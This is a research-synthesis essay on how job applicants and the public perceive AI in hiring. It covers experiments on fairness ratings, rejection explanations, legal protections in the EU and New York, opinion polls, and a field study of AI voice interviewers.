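In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) included a human acting alone as one type of decision-maker. They asked 1,598 Mechanical Turk workers to judge three kinds of government decision: where to send police patrols, which students a school should admit, and where to settle refugees so that they find work. Each participant read about one type of decision-maker for all three decisions and rated the procedure's fairness and accuracy from 1 to 7.

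| Who decides | Fairness | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| Human who always does their own analysis as well as using the algorithm's | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| Human who usually relies on the algorithm and only sometimes does their own analysis | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| Algorithm alone, with no human able to override it | 4.64 | 4.83 |

Participants gave the highest ratings to the procedure in which a human used the algorithm and also did the work. The highest and lowest ratings differed by a little over a third of a standard deviation, and every procedure scored above the midpoint, so participants didn't find any of them outrageous.

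Beliefs about accuracy explain part of the favorite's lead over the human alone, but not the algorithm's low score. Participants thought the algorithm was about as accurate as the human, yet rated it as less fair. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that people want more from a procedure than fewer mistakes.

In the third row, the official who usually followed the algorithm seemed about as fair as the official who worked without it. This is worrying because an employer could conclude that it only needs a person to click "approve".

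Lavanchy and colleagues' first study gives some reason to doubt this, because adding a manager at the end closed only about a quarter of the fairness gap. That manager never saw the applicants the program had removed, though, while Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's official could in principle look into any case. Participants in the government experiment also judged procedures without learning any results. They were about as willing to have a procedure used on themselves as on the public, but imagining this is very different from being turned down.

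People's willingness to apply under a hiring procedure is a separate question from how fair they think it is. In *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, an online experiment, participants prepared written job applications and decided whether to submit them for evaluation by a human, a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots), or either of two combinations of both. Involving the model reduced applications, even when a human also took part, and deterred women more than men. The effect came from people who had shown little taste for competition in an earlier task. Adding a human may therefore not bring back the applicants that AI deters.

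Applicants also can't see how much a reviewer does. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people who mostly followed severely biased AI recommendations also followed moderately biased ones, whichever race the AI favored, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Kyra Wilson, who led the study, cited a survey in which 80% of organizations using AI hiring tools said they didn't reject anyone without human review. If their reviewers behave like the participants, that review protects applicants less than it seems to.

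Who reviews the decision may also matter. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) found that the profile of the human decision-maker affected how able, well-meaning and honest they seemed. People who thought the decision-maker able and honest considered the decision fairer. But Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. Perhaps a reviewer's qualifications matter less to people who mainly want a quick answer.

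Studies of whether human involvement helps rejected applicants should examine it together with outcome favorability, as Choung, David and colleagues (2025) do in *Fairness and Trust in AI Decision-Making*. Human involvement helped accepted people more than rejected people in Moritz's simulated assessment and in Wang, Harper and Zhu's experiment with online workers, though the evidence from the latter is weaker. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that it improved rejected applicants' view of the organization. These findings suggest that human review makes AI hiring more acceptable in general, but its value to a rejected applicant is still uncertain.

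### Giving a reason for the rejection

An explanation costs an employer less than a human review, and Wang and colleagues' participants valued it about as much as the option of having a human from the start. *Rejected by an AI?* tested the effect of an explanation after a rejection, adapting a 2001 study of rejection letters for 921 working-age Austrians.

All participants imagined applying to be a senior marketing manager, having a rather unpleasant interview with questions that felt too personal, and receiving a rejection email. Either a human recruiter or an AI chatbot had conducted the interview and chosen who went through to the next round. Half of the emails gave no reason. The other half explained that the top candidates had at least 15 years of relevant experience and had worked in senior management and in the industry.

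On a scale from 1 to 5, the AI's unexplained rejection scored 1.86 for the fairness of the result, compared with 2.18 for the recruiter's. An explanation raised the AI's score to 2.18 but raised the recruiter's by only about 0.05, which could be due to chance. The gap therefore shrank from 0.32 points to about 0.05. In the abstract, the researchers write that explanations improved this rating for both the AI and the recruiter, but their own analysis doesn't support that for the recruiter.

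Explanations did improve the other ratings for both the AI and the recruiter. People thought the process was fairer, felt better treated and were more willing to recommend the company. The improvement in personal treatment was clearly larger for the AI. An AI that gave a reason scored 2.21, slightly above a recruiter who didn't (2.06). The recruiter who gave a reason still received the highest ratings overall.

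An explanation may help AI more because people can usually guess why a recruiter might have turned them down, while software could have made an unexplained decision for any reason. The AI's ratings also had more room to rise, since they started near the bottom of the scale.

The scores didn't rise very far. The highest average for process fairness was 2.32 out of 5, for the recruiter who gave a reason. The unpleasant interview probably kept all the scores low, so an explanation might help more or less after a decent interview. In this experiment, the explanation made people object less to the rejection but didn't make them approve of it.

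The finding seems to contradict several earlier ones. In Newman and colleagues' video-interview experiment, extra details made a human evaluator seem fairer but did not make an algorithm seem fairer. In Piercy and Baumler's study, an assurance that the algorithm was unbiased backfired. Esch, Werner and colleagues found that explaining an AI's allocations made no difference on average.

The content of the explanation may account for this. Newman's details and Piercy's assurance described the evaluator, while the Austrian email listed what the successful candidates had that the applicant lacked. An applicant with eight years of experience can check that reason and see that it is relevant to the job. Software can also count years of experience easily. An email saying that the AI had found another candidate's personality more suitable might have had the opposite effect. Esch's explanations did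 give reasons for particular decisions, but those decisions were about garden plots and work tasks, and people may not care much why they missed out on those.

Older participants felt less well treated by the AI, with a gap of about 0.27 points between a 55-year-old and a 25-year-old. Age made no clear difference when a recruiter decided. An employer hiring for senior jobs might therefore get a worse reaction to its chatbot than one hiring graduates.

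Much more detailed explanations are now possible. *Let's Get You Hired* (Bhattacharya and Verbert, 2025) describes a chatbot that scores how well a résumé matches a job description and explains the score. One AI agent plays a critical recruiter, another plays an encouraging mentor, and a third settles their disagreements. Twenty job seekers tried the chatbot and found it more trustworthy, fairer and more useful for deciding what to do next than the hiring methods they had experienced.

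The ratings are very weak evidence of whether people trust AI to reject them, because the chatbot had no job to give or refuse. Participants compared a helpful tool they had just used with their memories of real applications, including disappointing ones. The sample was also small, with 20 people recruited through LinkedIn and personal contacts. The comments are more useful. One job seeker in an earlier round complained of "the complete lack of meaningful feedback after rejections". Another said that general-purpose chatbots were too positive and that AI "shouldn't shield us from the harsh reality". At least some applicants care more about learning what was wrong with their application than about the company being nice.

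### What the law gives applicants

Laws in Europe and New York already require some of these measures. They differ in whether a rejected applicant can do anything with them.

| Law | What it provides | Closest feature in Wang and colleagues' experiment | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A limited right not to be subject to fully automated decisions, with human intervention and a way to contest the result | Human involvement (0.272 on average) and appeal (0.156) | In force, with amendments under negotiation |
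| EU AI Act | Human oversight of certain recruitment systems | Human involvement | Rules for these systems start on 2 December 2027 |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | A bias audit and notice to candidates | Bias audit (0.068) | In force |

The GDPR comes closest to what the job seekers wanted, but it has exceptions, and it only restricts certain decisions made *solely* by automated means. So it matters a lot how much a recruiter has to do before a decision stops being fully automated. A company that has someone approve the AI's rejections in bulk might argue that the right doesn't apply, and if Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's results carry over to hiring, the public might not even think this is unfair.

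The EU is also rewriting parts of the regulation. In October 2026, the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on its position on a package of changes to data protection and privacy rules (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The changes aren't law yet because the Council must still negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

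The AI Act classifies specified recruitment systems as high-risk and, as Wang and colleagues note, requires human oversight of them. That requirement governs how companies run the software and doesn't by itself give rejected applicants a way to have the decision reconsidered. Applicants will also have to wait for this oversight. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave final approval in June 2026 to amendments postponing the high-risk rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, one reason for the delay is that the technical standards weren't ready. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

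Local Law 144 requires employers in New York City to have covered hiring tools audited for bias and to notify candidates. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but the city's 2023 rules don't require employers to provide one.

Job seekers put the least weight on a bias audit, but audits can reveal patterns that individual appeals can't. A rejected applicant who appeals can learn whether the employer made a mistake in their case. Someone would need access to thousands of decisions to find out that the system recommends Black applicants for a particular job at half the rate of white ones.

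## What people say in polls and what they do when given a choice

Most people tell pollsters that they dislike AI in hiring, so laws that restrict it probably have public support. But a poll answer doesn't affect the respondent's own chances of getting a job. Someone who needs a job may agree to an AI interview, or even choose one, while disapproving of employers that use them.

### Opposition depends on how much the AI does

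In the clearest recent poll, YouGov (2026) asked British adults in July 2026 whether it is "acceptable or unacceptable" for employers to use AI "to help narrow down job applicants for roles". The Global Recruiter's *Majority think AI job sift is ‘unacceptable’* (2026) reports that 64% called it unacceptable and 26% acceptable. Acceptance was higher in middle-class households (30%) than in working-class ones (20%). TechRadar's *Workers are hitting back at employer plans to use AI to screen job applications* reports that YouGov polled 4,926 adults, so chance can't explain the 38-point gap between the two answers.

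It is harder to know what people were objecting to, because "help narrow down" could describe software that checks for a driving license or software that rejects most applicants before a recruiter sees them. Another survey, YouGov's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, asked whether using AI to evaluate job applications is always, sometimes or never morally acceptable. Of those surveyed, 11% said always, 41% sometimes and 35% never. The two surveys had different samples, so the wording may not explain the whole difference in results. Still, some people who reject AI screening in a yes-or-no question would probably allow exceptions if given the option.

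Americans made a similar distinction in a survey that the Pew Research Center, a polling and research organization, carried out in December 2022 and published in 2023. The Hill's *Americans Don’t Want AI To Decide If They Get A Job Or Not* gives the main results:

| Question | Against | In favor | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes the final hiring decision | 71% | 7% | 22% |
| AI reviews job applications | 41% | 28% | 30% |

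Opposition was 30 percentage points lower when the AI only reviewed applications. This is consistent with the experiments in which people objected most to AI acting alone. Pew also found that 66% of respondents would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions.

These answers are almost four years old, and few respondents could have spoken to an AI interviewer when they gave them. The later British poll gives no sign that opinion has softened, although the countries and questions differ too much for a direct comparison. About a tenth of British respondents took neither side, compared with 30% of Americans asked about reviewing applications. People may have made up their minds as AI hiring became more familiar, or the British question may have been easier to answer.

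Companies with an interest in recruitment report similar opinions among job seekers. The Independent's *Recruiters admit to using AI robots for job interviews* (2026) reports that 63% of 1,100 candidates surveyed by CV-Library, a job board, said AI-led recruitment was less fair than human judgment. It also reports that 53% of job seekers believed AI had rejected them without a human review. They could rarely have known this, but their suspicion casts doubt on the idea, from Yalcin and colleagues' research on customers, that people assume a person made a decision when the company doesn't say who did.

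### Opposing a practice is different from judging a decision

Polls measure opinions of a practice, usually before respondents have anything to gain or lose from a particular decision. The experiments in which people rated an AI's bad news as fairer than a manager's measured reactions to one decision that had already been made, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict, though they seem to. Similarly, a driver can vote against speed cameras and still find a fine easier to accept from a camera than from a police officer who seemed to dislike the driver.

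In the Pew survey, 71% of respondents opposed letting AI make the final decision. Nearly half thought AI would be better than humans at treating all applicants the same way, according to Construction Dive. If everyone answered both questions, at least one person in six thought AI would be more even-handed but still didn't want it to decide. Pew Research Center's *Americans' views on use of AI in hiring* describes opinion as skeptical and uncertain, with "notes of optimism".

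In a 2020 survey, 64% of European respondents agreed with a statement that algorithms "might be objective" but that they would feel uneasy if computers made decisions about them. The statement combines two claims, so some people may have agreed with only the second. But it describes the same attitude as that of Claudy and colleagues' participants, who rated AI as more impartial but mostly chose the HR manager.

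### Choosing an evaluator when money depends on it

One way to find out what people prefer is to give their choice real consequences. *Ethical Perspectives on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Hiring* (Hunkenschroer, 2022) reports an experiment that did this with 152 people, mostly students, at the Technical University of Munich. Each recorded a video answer to a typical interview question about overcoming a difficult challenge. They competed in groups of four for a €10 bonus, which went to whoever seemed most able to work independently.

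After recording their answers, participants ranked three possible evaluators: an AI that analyzed facial expressions, body language and voice, an experienced female recruiter, and an experienced male recruiter. Their first choice evaluated them 90% of the time and their second choice 10%, so they had good reason to rank honestly.

Hunkenschroer found that significantly more than half of the participants ranked a human first and concluded that people generally prefer human evaluators. But two of the three options were human, so random rankings would put a human first two-thirds of the time. A share above half is therefore not enough to show a preference for humans.

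Both men and women ranked the female recruiter well above the AI and the male recruiter. The AI did not rank significantly below the male recruiter, and women ranked the two almost equally. So participants preferred the female recruiter, but this experiment doesn't show that they preferred humans in general.

The AI also divided people. The average and standard deviation that Hunkenschroer reports for the 78 women fit only one set of rankings, in which 22 women put the AI first, 16 second and 40 last. The share who put it first, 28%, is not far below the third expected from random choices, but over half ranked it last.

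Women who believed that AI could reduce bias ranked it higher, as did women who had experienced more discrimination. Each extra point on either five-point scale roughly doubled the odds of a higher ranking. Competing against men didn't make women favor the AI overall, but it did among those who strongly believed that AI was less biased. The study included only 78 women, so this last result needs to be replicated. The link with past discrimination is more convincing because Koch-Bayram and colleagues found something similar in their video interviews.

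The chance to win money gives participants a reason to choose carefully, but it also changes what the choice measures. Participants won only if their evaluator scored them highest, so they should have picked the one they expected to favor them. A student could think the AI was the fairest of the three and still rank it last, expecting a less fair evaluator to give them a higher score.

In Chugunova and Luhan's experiment on redistributing money, 64% of participants preferred an algorithm as the decider, but on average participants were happier with a human's decisions. Job applicants may instead want a human beforehand but find a rejection easier to accept from a machine.

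The task could explain why the two patterns differ. Charm doesn't help much when someone is dividing money by a rule, so people have less reason to want a human to do it. Whatever the reason, people don't always choose the decider whose decisions they like best. They have to choose before they know how the decider will treat them, but they rate a decision after finding out.

### What 70,000 applicants did

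The largest study of behavior, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), was an experiment in a real hiring process, run with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits staff for other firms. It covered 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines between March and June 2025. The jobs paid about $280 to $435 a month.

The firm randomly divided the 67,056 eligible applications into three groups. It assigned 13,557 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter and 40,103 to one with an AI voice agent, and let the remaining 13,396 choose. The AI used the same interview guide as the recruiters and could ask follow-up questions. It told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would review the interview and make the decision. Applicants who completed the interview also took a test of language and analytical skills.

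The table compares applicants whom the firm assigned to an interviewer. The first three rows cover everyone assigned, including people who never finished an interview. The last two rows come from a survey that only 14% of invited applicants completed.

| Result | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% |
| Still in the job a month after starting | 5.42% | 4.62% |
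| Likelihood of recommending the firm, 1 to 10 | 8.97 | 8.84 |
| Reported gender discrimination by the interviewer | 3.30% | 5.98% |

Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes the first result as a 12% increase in job offers, which is correct but sounds larger than one extra offer for every hundred applicants. For applicants, it matters more that the AI did not harm them. Among the firm's recruiters, 36% had predicted that the AI's applicants would get fewer offers, and only 15% had predicted more.

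Jabarian and Henkel think the AI did better because it collected more useful information. It covered 6.8 of the 14 possible topics on average, compared with 5.5 for recruiters, and its interviews contained more of the back-and-forth that predicted offers in human interviews. In a newer version of the study, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report no decline in the productivity of the people hired, so the recruiters don't seem to have lowered their standards.

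Applicants gave the two kinds of interview similar fairness ratings. They found the AI less natural but no more stressful. The lower rate of reported discrimination is encouraging, but it is based on very few complaints, only 22 of them from applicants interviewed by a human. The survey also had a low response rate, and people who disliked the AI may have ignored the invitation.

The researchers also checked whether applicants gave flattering answers in the hope of getting the job. They surveyed some applicants straight after the interview and others only after the firm had made its final decision. Average answers didn't differ detectably between the two groups. The comparison wasn't designed to show whether rejection changed applicants' opinions. Although more than nine in ten got no offer, some of them hadn't been rejected, because the firm keeps applicants on file when a recruiter judges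 them suitable but has no matching job.

### Fewer people walked out than polls would suggest

In the interview transcripts, 5% of applicants who spoke to the AI ended the conversation because they didn't want to talk to it. Another 7% of the AI interviews failed for technical reasons. Applicants interviewed by the AI were less likely to accept a job offer, at about 92% compared with 94%, but the difference could be due to chance.

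British job seekers report much more resistance. HR Grapevine's *Making a bad system worse* (2026) cites a survey of 2,950 job seekers by the hiring-software company Greenhouse, in which 30% of the British candidates said they had left a hiring process because it included an AI interview, and another 19% said they would.

Several things could explain the gap between 5% and 30%. The Greenhouse figure covers every application a person can remember, while the field study's figure covers one interview. Applicants who ignored the AI's call wouldn't appear in the study's transcripts. People may also say they withdrew because of the AI when they didn't much want the job. British job seekers with other options can be choosier than people applying for a call-center job that pays well by local standards.

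The field study is still strong evidence, because the applicants wanted real jobs and the firm assigned their interviewers at random. One limit is that Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory position with the firm after the experiment ended, although the firm had no role in the analysis. A more important limit is that the AI didn't make the hiring decisions. The experiment shows that people will talk to an AI interviewer, but not that they would accept being rejected by one.

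### Why most applicants chose the AI

Of the applicants who were offered a choice of interviewer and made one, 78% picked the AI. The polls would lead us to expect the opposite, and in Claudy and colleagues' experiment most people chose the HR manager. The difference may be explained by what people were choosing, since Claudy's participants chose who would decide, while these applicants chose only who would ask the questions.

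Applicants probably chose the AI mainly for convenience. It could interview them whenever they liked, including immediately after the invitation, while a recruiter had to find a free slot. Many were probably also applying to competing recruitment firms, so a quick interview could get them a job sooner.

Applicants also chose the AI more often when the alternative was a phone interview (82%, among those who applied online) than when it was a face-to-face interview (69%, among those who came to a recruitment office). In YouGov's British polling, 70% of people said they would want their next interview to be face to face, and only 6% by telephone. People may therefore be more willing to choose an AI over a phone interview than over a face-to-face one. But the office applicants also had to tell a recruiter which interviewer they wanted, and some may have felt awkward turning down the person in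 front of them.

The way the firm offered the choice may have led more applicants to pick the AI. If applicants didn't respond to the invitation in time, the AI called them, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted. Some of the 78% who picked the AI therefore did so while already on the phone with it, when continuing was the easiest option.

Applicants' opinions about AI made a modest difference to which interviewer they chose. Among applicants who answered the survey, 77% of those who expected AI to affect them positively at work chose the AI interviewer, and 65% of those who expected it to affect them negatively still did. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' job seekers were more willing to apply to employers using AI than to call the practice legitimate.

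### The people who choose AI may not be typical

Applicants who chose the AI scored slightly lower on the tests than those who chose a recruiter, averaging 3.14 out of 6 in language, compared with 3.37, and 47.5 out of 100 in analytical skills, compared with 49.8. Perhaps people who are less confident in English find it less embarrassing to make mistakes in front of software, or perhaps stronger candidates believed they would impress a person.

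The evidence for this sorting is limited. Applicants took the tests after the interview, so the scores leave out anyone who had already dropped out, and different kinds of people may have dropped out with each interviewer. To account for this, Jabarian and Henkel compared applicants who chose an interviewer with those the firm had assigned to the same one. The differences were in the same direction, but three of the four were no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for applicants' backgrounds.

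Even a small difference can matter if employers notice it. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes research by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi that treats the choice of interviewer as a signal, an action that reveals something an employer can't observe directly. Applicants pick the interviewer they expect to look better with, and an employer can infer from the choice what kind of person usually makes it.

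Suppose, with invented numbers that exaggerate the real difference, that 500 of 1,000 applicants are strong and 500 are weak. If 70% of the strong ones and 86% of the weak ones choose the AI, 78% choose it overall:

- Of the 780 who choose the AI, 350 are strong, or 45%.
- Of the 220 who choose the recruiter, 150 are strong, or 68%.

An employer who knew these figures would prefer a candidate who had asked for a recruiter over one who had chosen the AI and interviewed equally well. A strong candidate who chose the AI because it could call at nine in the evening would lose out.

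Jabarian and Reshidi used data from the field experiment to model three situations. In the first, employers ignore which interviewer applicants choose. Applicants gain by picking whichever interviewer makes them look better, and employers hire more people, including more who don't suit the job. In the second, employers consider the choice when hiring, but applicants don't know it. Employers hire better, strong applicants benefit, and weak ones do worse. In the third, applicants know that employers consider their choice. Employers and strong applicants gain slightly, while weak applicants are still worse off than if the firm had assigned interviewers at random.

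These results come from a model and depend on its assumptions about how strategically people behave. Few applicants for a call-center job probably consider what their choice of interviewer reveals. But if employers began to use that choice in hiring decisions, advice to ask for the human would spread quickly, and the share choosing AI would be an even less accurate measure of what people like.

The research also gives a reason to be careful with the 78%. People who choose the AI may be less confident of impressing a recruiter, more relaxed about technology or in more of a hurry, so even if they say they were happy with it, we can't assume that the applicants who avoided it would have been. The randomly assigned groups are a better guide, and their ratings were about equal.

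### People who never apply

Everyone in the call-center experiment had already applied, so it didn't measure how many people stay away when they hear that an employer uses AI. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, a working paper published by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, reports a field experiment on this question. The researchers randomly varied what they told 4,562 job seekers about how they would be matched with employers. Participation was about a quarter lower among those told that AI did the matching than among those told that humans did it or not told who did.

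That is a large effect for a small change in wording, and it matches the polls more closely than anything in the call-center study does. But the people who stayed away may not have thought AI was unfair. The paper's subtitle refers to job seekers' "expectations of competition", so some may have expected AI to bring in more rivals for each job. People also give up less by skipping a matching service than by hanging up on an interviewer when a job is within reach.

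The length of an AI interview can put applicants off as much as the use of AI. In the two field experiments in *Better Together*, only about a quarter of the applicants invited to an AI interview completed it. The researchers attribute this to the interview's length of 30 to 40 minutes. There was no human interview of the same length for comparison, so we can't tell how many people objected to the AI itself.

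The disclosure experiment suggests that employers who are open about using AI may lose applicants to those who say nothing. This could give employers a reason not to disclose it wherever the law doesn't require everyone to give notice.
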